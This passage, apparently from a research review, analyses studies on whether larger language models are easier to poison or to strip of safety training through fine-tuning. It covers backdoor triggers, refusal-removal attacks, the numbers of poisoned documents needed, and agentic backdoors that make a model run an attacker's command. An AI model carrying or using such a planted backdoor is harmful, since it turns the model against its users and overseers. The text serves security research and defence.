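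The team also did not estimate how many harmful examples each model needs to reach a given level of harm, which is the more natural meaning of learning quickly from "minimal exposure". Their runs provide some of the data needed, but the four doses span a fourfold range, so the estimates would be coarse, and they could not be made for any model already over the chosen level at 25 examples.

Another problem is that StrongREJECT gives better harmful answers higher scores. Suppose fine-tuning makes a small and a large model each answer half of the harmful requests, and the small model's answers average 0.5 and the large model's 0.8. If both models started at zero, their learned scores would be 0.25 and 0.40, a gap of 0.15 even though they lost their refusals equally easily. Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning doesn't remove this gap, because a model that refuses everything scores near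 zero however capable it is.

Bowen and colleagues chose this kind of score, reasoning that a model must be both willing and able to do harm before anyone can misuse it. That makes sense for estimating danger, but a plain refusal rate would be more informative about whether safety training is easier to remove from larger models. A regression on refusal rates would show how much of the 0.063 comes from willingness and how much from better answers.

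The learned score also includes any increase in harmfulness caused by the harmless examples. Qi and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. If larger models are more prone to this, the poison would not explain all of the size trend. Subtracting each model's score in the run with no poisoned examples, instead of its score before any fine-tuning, would isolate the effect of the poison.

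### Gemma 2

In most model series, larger versions were more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning. Larger Gemma 2 models were less susceptible, by enough to weaken the overall result.

Bowen and colleagues examined it by fitting a second regression that gives each series its own slope as well as its own constant. Gemma 2 had the lowest estimated slope. But they decided to look closely at Gemma 2 only after seeing that it was unusual, so taking its estimate at face value will tend to exaggerate how unusual it is. Even if all eight series had the same true slope, the estimates would differ by chance, and the lowest would on average be about 1.4 standard errors below the true value.

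They corrected for this with a Bayesian shrinkage estimator. The idea is to treat the eight slopes as a family and pull each one towards the family average:

adjusted slope = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × average slope

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when a series gives a precise estimate and smaller when the estimate is noisy, so a slope that looks extreme mainly because of noise gets pulled back the most. (This is the simplest form of such an estimator.) After the correction, Gemma 2 had these slopes, with the estimated probability that the true slope is negative in brackets:

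| Dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | −0.020 (>0.999) | −0.059 (0.970) | −0.063 (0.962) |
| Political bias | −0.138 (0.999) | −0.172 (>0.999) | −0.141 (>0.999) |
| Code backdoor | −0.021 (0.746) | −0.012 (0.627) | −0.011 (0.637) |

Google released Gemma 2 in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. For harmful answers after five epochs, its slope is −0.063, which is as steep as the overall trend but negative. This slope predicts that the largest version will score about 0.16 lower than the smallest. The negative trend is steeper for political bias, and there is hardly any trend for the code backdoor.

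Probabilities above 0.999 are hard to take literally when the slope comes from three sizes of one model series, because three points give very little information about how far off the slope might be. In the preprint's appendix, Bowen and colleagues apply a second correction, a frequentist method designed for estimates selected because they were extreme. For harmful answers after the first epoch, it gives a slope of −0.004 with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.060, which is no evidence of a trend. After the fifth epoch, it gives −0.122, with an interval from −0.207 to −0.035. Both methods give a negative trend by the end of training, but they differ on how steep it was and how early it appeared.

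The preprint offers two possible explanations. One is that distillation may have given the smaller versions more ability than their parameter counts suggest, including the ability to learn quickly from a few examples. The other is that the smallest version is unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones being unusually robust. Gemma 2 2B was more vulnerable than other models of similar size. Both explanations can be true, because distillation could be why the 2B model is so vulnerable. The conference paper still raises the question of whether the small models are vulnerable or the large ones robust, but it omits the distillation explanation.

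If the larger Gemma 2 models resist poisoning, it would be worth defenders finding out what Google did and copying it. But the 2B model may just be easy to poison, in which case there may be nothing to copy, and a small model can be as risky as a large one.

Sun and colleagues later saw a similar split between Qwen 2 and Gemma 2, but concluded that size had no consistent relationship with the attack's success. They disagree with Bowen and colleagues mostly because they looked for a pattern that held across all the families they tested, while Bowen and colleagues' regression controlled for differences between families when estimating the effect of size. A developer's 70B model could be more susceptible than the same developer's 8B model but less susceptible than another company's 8B model, so someone choosing between models from different companies would learn little from parameter counts.

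When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the size trend became statistically significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except for the code backdoor after the first epoch, where it was marginal. They consider this worrying because other developers may not be able to reproduce whatever made Gemma 2 different.

The coefficients for all eight series are a better guide than those that leave out Gemma 2. Removing the one series that goes against a trend will nearly always make the trend look stronger, and the team had just corrected for the opposite mistake of reading too much into a series because it stood out. Without a known reason why Gemma 2 is different, nobody can say whether the next series will behave like it or like the other seven.

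### LoRA and the lowest poisoning rates

All 360 runs used LoRA at rank 16. Bowen and colleagues think full fine-tuning is unlikely to give very different results, partly because LoRA "approximately maintains the relative number of trainable parameters across models". This is not correct at a fixed rank, because the relative number falls as a model's weight matrices get wider. At rank 16 it is about 0.8% for a matrix of width 4,096, which is typical of a 7B model, and 0.4% for one of width 8,192, which is typical of a 70B model.

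The larger models therefore learned more harmful behaviour while training a smaller share of their parameters. This might mean that LoRA understates the size trend. But LoRA could also overstate it, if small models lose more than large ones do when training can only adjust a few directions in each matrix. The team also used one learning rate for every size, and a rate that suits a 7B model may be too low or too high for a 70B one. Without runs that use full fine-tuning, or that vary the rank and the learning rate, the results show the size trend only for this recipe. The team says the recipe is common, and an attacker with limited hardware would probably use something like it.

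The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.5%, or one example in 200. This is low for an attacker who assembles the training data, but Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the real rate could be orders of magnitude lower for an outsider who plants text on the web.

They looked for signs of what happens further down by adding an interaction to the regression, a term that allows the size trend to change with the poisoning rate:

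learned score = α(series) + β₁ log *N* + β₂ log *p* + β₃ (log *N* × log *p*) + error

The size trend at poisoning rate *p* is β₁ + β₃ log *p*. If β₃ is positive, the trend weakens as *p* falls, and larger models would no longer be more vulnerable than smaller ones at low rates. If β₃ is zero, the trend is the same at every rate.

After one epoch, β₃ was positive for harmful answers and political bias, meaning that size mattered less at lower poisoning rates, which would be good news for developers of large models. For harmful answers, this effect disappeared from the second epoch on. For political bias, β₃ turned negative from the third epoch on, so size mattered more at lower rates. It was never significant for the code backdoor. Bowen and colleagues see no good evidence in these results that the size trend depends on the poisoning rate, and they caution against reading much into the analysis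 because it was exploratory.

The warning is needed because the tested rates span only a factor of four, from 0.5% to 2%, and a trend that hardly changes over that range could still vanish at 0.01%. Yet in the same preprint, the team argues from the size trend that future models are likely to be vulnerable at rates "well below 0.5%". The regression can't support this, because it shows only that larger models tended to end up more harmful at rates between 0.5% and 2%. It includes no data on whether a model of any size learns from a smaller share of poisoned data.

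The study also cannot separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples, because all the training sets were the same size. The lowest dose was 25 poisoned examples, a rate of 0.5%. In a dataset of five million, 25 examples would be a rate of 0.0005%, and a rate of 0.5% would take 25,000 examples. An outsider with a few web pages could supply the 25 but not the 25,000, so whether such an attacker could match even the lowest dose depends on whether the count or the rate matters. Finding out requires experiments that vary the size of the training set while holding the number of poisoned examples fixed.

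## Whether larger models lose safety training faster or simply learn everything faster

Larger models could end up more harmful after the same poisoned fine-tuning because they learn any content, including harmful content, from fewer examples, or because their safety training in particular is easier to undo. Bowen and colleagues mention both as possible reasons why vulnerability tended to increase with size across their 24 models, and leave the question to future researchers. Better safety training might help if the second explanation is right, but if the first is, developers could hardly remove the weakness without also making their models worse at learning useful things. A third possibility is that some attacks work only on models able to learn an intermediate skill, as Bowen and colleagues note of one that succeeded on GPT-4 and failed on GPT-3.5.

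### A test that would separate them

Bowen and colleagues suggest checking whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. One way to make this precise is to count the examples a model needs to reach some fixed level of the new behaviour, and to suppose that this number falls as a power of model size *N*:

examples needed (harmful) ∝ *N*^(−*a*)

examples needed (harmless) ∝ *N*^(−*b*)

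If *a* and *b* are equal, general learning speed accounts for the whole trend. If *a* is larger, something about safety training also contributes. Suppose a 7B model loses its safety training after 40 harmful examples and a 70B model after 10, which makes *a* about 0.6. If the two models also need 40 and 10 examples to learn a harmless behaviour, *b* is the same and learning speed explains the whole trend. If they need 40 and 30, *b* is only about 0.12 and learning speed explains a small part of it.

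The result of comparing harmful with harmless fine-tuning depends heavily on the harmless behaviour chosen. Harmful fine-tuning mostly removes a trained behaviour, refusal, so teaching the model an unfamiliar skill would be a poor comparison. Removing another behaviour that the developer trained in, such as ending each answer with an offer of further help, would be a closer match. If larger models lost that behaviour as readily as they lose refusal, it would suggest that they quickly lose anything learned in fine-tuning, not just safety training.

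### Learning speed in pretraining

The standard reference for the claim that larger models learn from fewer examples is a study of pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion on web text. They measured the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Their fitted formula for a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens is

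loss = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*]^0.095

A larger *N* shrinks the first term, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller *D*. For a loss of 3.0, the formula gives about 1.1 billion tokens for a model with 100 million parameters and about 560 million for one with a billion. For an easier target of 3.3, the larger model needs only about 17% fewer tokens. A loss of 2.8 is beyond the smaller model however much text it sees. (These are rough figures, because the published constants are rounded.)

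Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, found a similar pattern in how quickly models memorise. They trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured how many passes through the training data each model needed to memorise a given share of it. They counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top guess given the text before it. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the data, even with a fixed learning rate, but size made almost no difference to the number needed to memorise 40%.

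The one exception was when models had to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In that case, smaller models memorised faster at first, and larger ones overtook them only at a threshold between 60% and 70%. The exception disappeared on a much larger dataset of 39 billion tokens.

In both studies, the advantage of larger models grows as the target becomes more demanding. Removing refusal doesn't seem demanding, since ten examples were enough in half of the tests on a 7B model. Faster general learning might therefore make larger models only modestly more vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. But both teams trained models from scratch, and neither tested fine-tuning.

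The nearest evidence from fine-tuning is the 2023 "James Bond" experiment, in which larger T5 models learned the planted association more readily, although none of the models had safety training. So vulnerability can increase with model size for reasons unrelated to safety training, at least for some behaviours.

Tirumala and colleagues also studied forgetting. They added a batch of new text to training once, continued with the usual data, and tracked how much of the batch the model still had memorised. The share dropped quickly and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models. This suggests that safety training should last longer in larger models. However, the new text came from the same source as the rest of the data, whereas harmful fine-tuning trains directly against the earlier safety training. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language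 Models* (2025) describes a harder case, in which models train on English, then French, then German. Larger models adapted best without losing earlier knowledge, but only when combined with protective methods, one of which mixes old data back in. An attacker would have no reason to do the same with examples of refusals.

### Elasticity and the compression argument

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour, and that larger models do so more strongly. The paper, which won a Best Paper award at the 2025 ACL conference, is the main support for the view that safety training is easier to undo in larger models.

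They call this tendency elasticity. They define a model as elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than the original fine-tuning, can return it to within a fixed distance of its pretrained state. Elasticity has two parts. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour when a developer fine-tunes it. Rebound means that the more thoroughly a developer has fine-tuned a model, the faster it reverts when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

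The theory starts from an equivalence between prediction and compression. A good compressor gives short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, so a token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Training a model to predict a dataset therefore also makes it better at compressing that dataset. Ji and colleagues treat a model's whole training history as a single compression job on three pooled datasets: pretraining data, alignment data (from safety training or similar fine-tuning), and data from any later fine-tuning. Each dataset counts in proportion to its size, so the pretraining data dominates.

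Under their theorem, as the third dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes about *k* times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data, where *k* is how many times larger the pretraining data is than the alignment data. They compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a soft spring joined to it end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further.

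Model size enters this theory only through the assumption that larger models can represent longer token sequences exactly, and the factor *k* is the same for any sequence length. The theorem therefore predicts a difference between a small and a large model only if their ratios of pretraining data to alignment data differ. Any such effect would come from the amounts of data rather than the number of parameters.

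Several of the assumptions are also far from practice:

- The model learns all three datasets together. Real developers and attackers train in sequence, and the order matters.
- The datasets are independent of one another. Harmful examples contradict safety training directly.
- The later data is much smaller than the alignment data. In the team's own experiments, the later set had up to 2,000 examples and the earlier one as few as 1,000.
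- All three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory.

There is a problem with the direction of the change, too. The theorem concerns a "normalised" compression rate, equal to a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a rise in it means better compression, although the paper's commentary treats smaller values as better. The proof also drops a term of the same size as the one it keeps. Let *X* be the relative weight of a sequence in the pretraining data, scaled to average 1, and E[1/*X*] the average of its reciprocal. With the missing term restored, the rates of change are approximately

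alignment data: (E[1/*X*] − 1) / *k*

pretraining data: −(E[1/*X*] − 1) / *k*²

E[1/*X*] is greater than 1 whenever the weights vary, so the two rates have opposite signs, whereas in the theorem both rise. The factor of *k* still holds. But under the definition as printed, later training would make the alignment data slightly easier to compress, contrary to the spring analogy, so the evidence for elasticity has to come from the experiments.

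### What the elasticity experiments found

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models (Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion) on three datasets, and saved each model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier versions on text generated by later ones, and later versions on text generated by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' text gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons.

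However, the gaps range from 0.0002 to 0.096, and the paper gives no error bars. A later version has already passed through the earlier stage, so it's unsurprising that it predicts the earlier text well, with or without any pull towards pretraining. Resistance also doesn't grow with size here, since the average gap over each model's nine comparisons is 0.024 for Llama 2 7B and 0.022 for the 13B version.

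The rebound experiments are closer to harmful fine-tuning. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. These were safe and unsafe answers in one task, and favourable and hostile film reviews in the other. With Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, the versions trained on more positive data started better, fell faster, and ended up worse. General learning speed doesn't obviously explain why more positive training would lead to a worse final result, so this is the paper's strongest evidence for elasticity.

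To test the effect of size, the team repeated the procedure on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' scores fell faster over the first negative examples and more slowly afterwards. The paper shows this only as curves, with no slopes or significance tests. Each curve pools all four amounts of positive data, so it is unclear whether the surprising finding that more positive training leads to a worse outcome also becomes stronger with size. A run on a 72B model showed only that it was also elastic. The abstract states that elasticity increases with model size, but the limitations section leaves to future work "quantitatively analyzing whether elasticity intensifies as model parameters increase". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless lists stronger rebound in larger models among the experimental findings validating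 the theory.

Faster learning would produce the same curves. A model that learns quickly from negative examples drops steeply, then has little further to fall because it is near the bottom of the scale. Two of the team's extra checks make this explanation more plausible. The size pattern appeared for film reviews, which have nothing to do with safety. It also appeared when the team reversed the order, training on hostile reviews first and favourable ones second, so the larger models adapted faster to the most recent data in both directions.

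Ji and colleagues compared copies of the small model TinyLlama from different stages of pretraining, ranging from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens, all with the same number of parameters. Copies with more pretraining lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster. This is consistent with the idea that more pretraining data draws a model more strongly back to its pretrained behaviour, but also with the idea that a better-trained network learns faster.

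### Whether models really return to their pretrained state

If harmful fine-tuning worked by undoing safety training, the fine-tuned model should resemble the model before that training. In later experiments, the resemblance was partial at most.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) directly tests whether reversing fine-tuning fully restores a model. The model was fine-tuned on positive film reviews for up to 1,024 steps, then trained in the opposite direction until its behaviour scores returned to their starting values. Full restoration would also have returned the probability it assigned to the original reviews to its starting value. After the reversal, however, the average log-probability per token was −2.893 for the model first trained for 128 steps and −2.874 for the one trained for 1,024, compared with −3.000 for the untouched model. The earlier training had therefore left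 a lasting trace, which was larger after more steps.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, most with 32 billion parameters, with their pretrained versions. On 320 questions about harmful topics, all seven fine-tuned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained model, and the question-by-question correlation averaged only 0.30. Hossain and colleagues found that safety-trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters generally stayed less harmful than their base versions after both underwent the same attacks, but the opposite was true of Llama 3 models.

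Research on how refusal works suggests a simpler reason why it is easy to remove. Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier on models' internal activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 95% to 98% of the time in models with safety training, and 91% to 94% of the time in three base models without any. Models apparently learn to tell the two apart in pretraining, and safety training mostly teaches them to refuse. A few examples can undo the refusals without removing that ability. This could be equally true at every size, and the six models that the team attacked were too close in size to show a trend.

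### Which explanation fits better

If safety training were more fragile in larger models, harmless fine-tuning should also damage it more in those models. The few available figures don't show this. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had a harmfulness score of 0.30 after one epoch on a set of ordinary instructions, compared with 0.20 for Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.22 for Qwen 2.5 32B. The difference between the two Qwen models is within the margin of error. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that, after fine-tuning on machine-written data, Llama 8B gave critically harmful answers 41% of the time and a larger Llama model 26%. Some kinds of fine-tuning even made the larger model slightly safer. These comparisons cover only two or three models each, so they can't rule out a trend, but they weigh against the idea that safety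 training is more fragile in larger models.

The evidence better supports the explanation that larger models learn everything faster. This would account for the size trend in models with no safety training, the film-review results in both directions, and the pretraining studies. The evidence that safety training is especially weak in large models comes only from three Qwen models on a chart. The support for general learning speed is still indirect, because none of these teams gave models of different sizes matched harmful and harmless training and compared how many examples each needed.

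That experiment would need several model families with at least three or four sizes each, and two harmless datasets alongside the harmful one: one that breaks a trained habit and one that teaches something new. It would need doses well below 25 examples to avoid the ceiling effect, and it would have to count plain refusals instead of scoring answer quality. Bowen and colleagues have already built most of what it requires. Fine-tuning their 24 models on the two harmless datasets at four doses would take 192 more runs.

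## Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned examples matters. If the share matters, larger models are protected because they usually train on more text, which dilutes the poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean data. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

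### The 72 models

The team came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. It pretrained its models from scratch. This costs far more than fine-tuning existing models, but it let the team control all of their training data.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The training text therefore grew from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This gives eight combinations of model size and data, each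 with three poison counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was a backdoor meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have tested a backdoor that switches off refusals until the model had learned to refuse, because a model without safety training continues a harmful text much as it continues any other. Using gibberish also avoids the problem with scoring harmful answers by their quality, because larger models are no better than small ones at writing it.

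The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model would be choosing between at each token. Random text has a much higher perplexity than ordinary text. They generated continuations of 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

### Where the backdoor appears

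With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase in perplexity was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

The three counts are far apart, so a sizeable difference between models could go unnoticed in these results alone. If the smallest model needed 240 documents and the largest 110, the attack would fail on both at 100 and succeed on both at 250. The team's measurements during training are more precise. In the charts in Anthropic's summary of the work, the backdoor appears in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after they have seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and in the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250. The larger models may therefore need somewhat fewer documents.

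That trend is not very orderly, though. With 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model picked up the backdoor first, about 45% of the way through training, followed by the 7- and 13-billion models at 55% to 60% and the 600-million model at about 75%. By the end of training, perplexity had risen by only about 240 in the smallest model, compared with 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the four curves nearly overlapped. "Near-constant" is a fair description of these results, but a 600-million-parameter model may be slightly harder to poison.

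### The same count is a smaller share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table gives this total as a share of the training text. Its last column shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the training text, the share that Yiming Zhang and colleagues assumed in earlier work on pretraining.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
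|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues found that poisoning the largest model takes about as many documents as poisoning the smallest. If attackers needed to poison a fixed share of the training data, it would take nearly 22 times as many.

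The paper's conclusion that attacks become easier as models grow rests on opportunity, since developers of larger models collect more of the web and so pick up more of the pages an attacker has planted. Suppose an attacker can write web pages but can't choose which ones a developer collects, and both a small and a larger model need 250 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor. With invented percentages for illustration, if the small model's developer collects 1% of such pages, the attacker must plant 25,000. If the larger model's developer collects 20%, the attacker needs to plant only 1,250.

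The 13-billion-parameter model looks about 22 times as susceptible as the 600-million one when measured by poisoning rate, but the two are nearly equal when measured by the number of poisoned documents. The only evidence here that larger models learn the backdoor from fewer documents is the slight delay in the smallest model.

The practical argument also depends on larger models being trained on more text. When a developer trains a small and a large model on the same dataset, both see the same poisoned documents. Anthropic adds that attackers were already limited mainly by whether they could get their text into a training set at all, and needing fewer poisoned documents doesn't help an attacker who can't do that.

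### Do sample efficiency and dilution cancel out?

One explanation for the constant count is that two effects offset each other. Larger models learn from fewer examples, but they also see more clean text that might wash out the poison. Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed, *P*, depends on the number of parameters *N* and the number of clean tokens *D*:

*P* ∝ *N*^(−*a*) × *D*^*c*

Here *a* is the benefit of size for learning and *c* is the effect of dilution. At 20 tokens per parameter, *D* is proportional to *N*, so *P* ∝ *N*^(*c* − *a*). If *P* is constant, *a* and *c* must be about equal, but both could be large or both close to zero.

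The extra runs on half and twice the usual amount of text help to decide between these, because they change *D* without changing *N*. The 600-million-parameter models picked up the backdoor after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether they trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2-billion models needed about 100 to 200, also regardless of the amount of text. Dilution therefore had little effect, and if *c* is small, *a* must be small too. A large benefit from size would have been easy to see in the runs with 100 documents. With *a* at 0.6 and no dilution, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed only about 25 to 40 documents, roughly a sixth as many as the smallest model, and those runs would have succeeded.

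Smaller effects of model size and amount of text could still be cancelling each other out. If *c* were 0.2, four times as much text would raise the number of poisoned documents needed by only about a third, well within the spread of these results. If *a* were 0.2 and nothing offset it, the number needed would nearly halve from the smallest model to the largest.

Souly and colleagues first write that size may make poisoning more effective, provided that extra clean data weakens the attack at least slightly. They then combine their result with that of Bowen and colleagues and conclude that larger models trained on more data "will be increasingly susceptible" to backdoors. Neither set of experiments supports a conclusion this strong. Clean data barely weakened the attack in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, and the backdoor dataset was the only one on which Bowen and colleagues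 found no significant size trend.

Clean text hardly dilutes this kind of poison, plausibly because the trigger phrase is so unusual that almost nothing in the other 260 billion tokens teaches the model what should follow it. If the poison instead slanted a model's view of a well-known politician, a larger collection of text would also contain more ordinary writing about that politician. The number of poisoned documents needed might then not stay constant, but this can't be determined from the 72 models.

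The team also tested a second behaviour. They resumed pretraining a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia series, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, but that number was not 250. In one test with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the model needed about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples. The team found that poisoned examples were less effective individually when packed densely into each batch, and suggests that a model needs a certain number of training steps containing poison. If so, the figure of 250 applies only to one behaviour and one way of spreading the documents through training.

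### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues ran a similar test on fine-tuning, with a backdoor that affects safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. The training data mixed poisoned examples with harmless instructions, and they varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They recorded only whether the model complied or refused, not the quality of its answers.

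The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The team fitted this equation to the results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

For a 50% success rate, the equation gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations could fit equally well, but any reasonable curve through these points would show that dataset size has only a weak effect.

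The hundredfold increase in clean data, however, came from harmless instructions, which don't contradict the backdoor. For every poisoned example, the data also included one harmful request without the trigger, answered by a refusal, so the number of refusals grew with the number of poisoned examples. The test shows that irrelevant data doesn't dilute poison much, but a larger set of refusals might have diluted it more.

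The order of the data also mattered. When the team put all the poisoned examples after the clean ones, the attack needed more poisoned examples after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. The team has no good explanation for this.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, showed the same overall pattern. In the version that involved switching to German, the success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the version with harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. This difference isn't reliable evidence about model size, because the team also lists OpenAI's undisclosed fine-tuning method and learning rate among the possible reasons. The team used each model at only one size, so the fine-tuning experiments don't test whether larger models are easier to poison.

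They also found that raising the fine-tuning service's learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Using a hundred times more clean data had a much smaller effect. This makes it a more serious weakness that Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every model size.

### An informal test with ten examples

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, described an informal experiment in which larger models seemed easier to compromise than smaller ones. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reported that she had used ten poisoned examples to fine-tune an open-weight model to produce code with a serious security flaw. This took about an hour and cost less than $100.

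The number ten is believable, since Qi and colleagues had undone much of a 7B model's safety training with ten examples. The remark about size is much weaker evidence because the article omits the model names, sizes and success rates, how many models she compared, and whether they came from the same family. Her result is in the same direction as Bowen and colleagues' estimate for code backdoors, but adds very little support for it.

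### How clean training wears the backdoor away

The effect of poisoned data can fade if training continues on clean data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 harmless examples. In the Pythia model, further clean pretraining reduced the success rate slowly, and the speed depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind of backdoor lasts longest.

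This decay makes the result for the 13-billion-parameter model more surprising. Its 250 poisoned documents were spread over 260 billion tokens, so it trained on about a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next, compared with about 48 million for the smallest model. If clean text erased the backdoor at the same speed in both, the backdoor should have been harder to build up in the large model. Either clean text erases the backdoor too slowly to matter over these distances, or larger models better retain what they learn from rare examples, as Tirumala and colleagues found for memorised text.

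The poisoned documents were also spread evenly through the training data, so the model kept seeing new ones until the end. An outside attacker's pages might instead fall into one early stretch of the data, followed by a long run of clean text that would usually be longer for a larger model. Souly and colleagues did not compare model sizes under these conditions, nor did they test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training.

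### The follow-ups have used smaller models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repetition of the experiment above 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading mixture-of-experts models, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

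*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, tested a more complex behaviour in smaller models. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, so the poison was equally diluted for each model and only the number of parameters changed. They then trained the models to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poison taught the models to run a command of the attacker's choosing when a trigger was present.

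Under these conditions, larger models were much more vulnerable. With one kind of trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With another kind, it succeeded on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so these percentages are higher than the success rates per attempt. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, the first set would correspond to about 0.4%, 2% and 8% per attempt. The choice of measure doesn't change the order of the models or the risk to a defender whose agent handles thousands of requests.

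This is the clearest evidence from pretraining that larger models are more susceptible when the data is held fixed. Size made little difference in the gibberish result. One possible reason for the difference is that the harder behaviour has to survive several further stages of training before it can be observed. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through those stages, which would mean that size helps a model keep the backdoor rather than learn it.

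The harder behaviour also needs far more poison. The main results come from a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which in this experiment meant about 500,000 short documents. When the team cut the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model, using the weaker trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The 0.8% and 1.4% figures come from single runs and are probably indistinguishable. An attacker with 250 documents could not expect much from this attack, so the number that was enough in the gibberish experiment doesn't apply to backdoors in general.

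Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured the damage to general quality by how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This damage, Δ, followed a power law in the poisoning rate ε, Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*, and both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A larger *C* means more damage, but a larger *a* makes the damage shrink faster as the rate falls, so whether a larger model is damaged more depends on the rate. The number of poisoned documents alone would not predict the outcome.

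*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poison that was hidden in public discussions and favoured one of two named alternatives.

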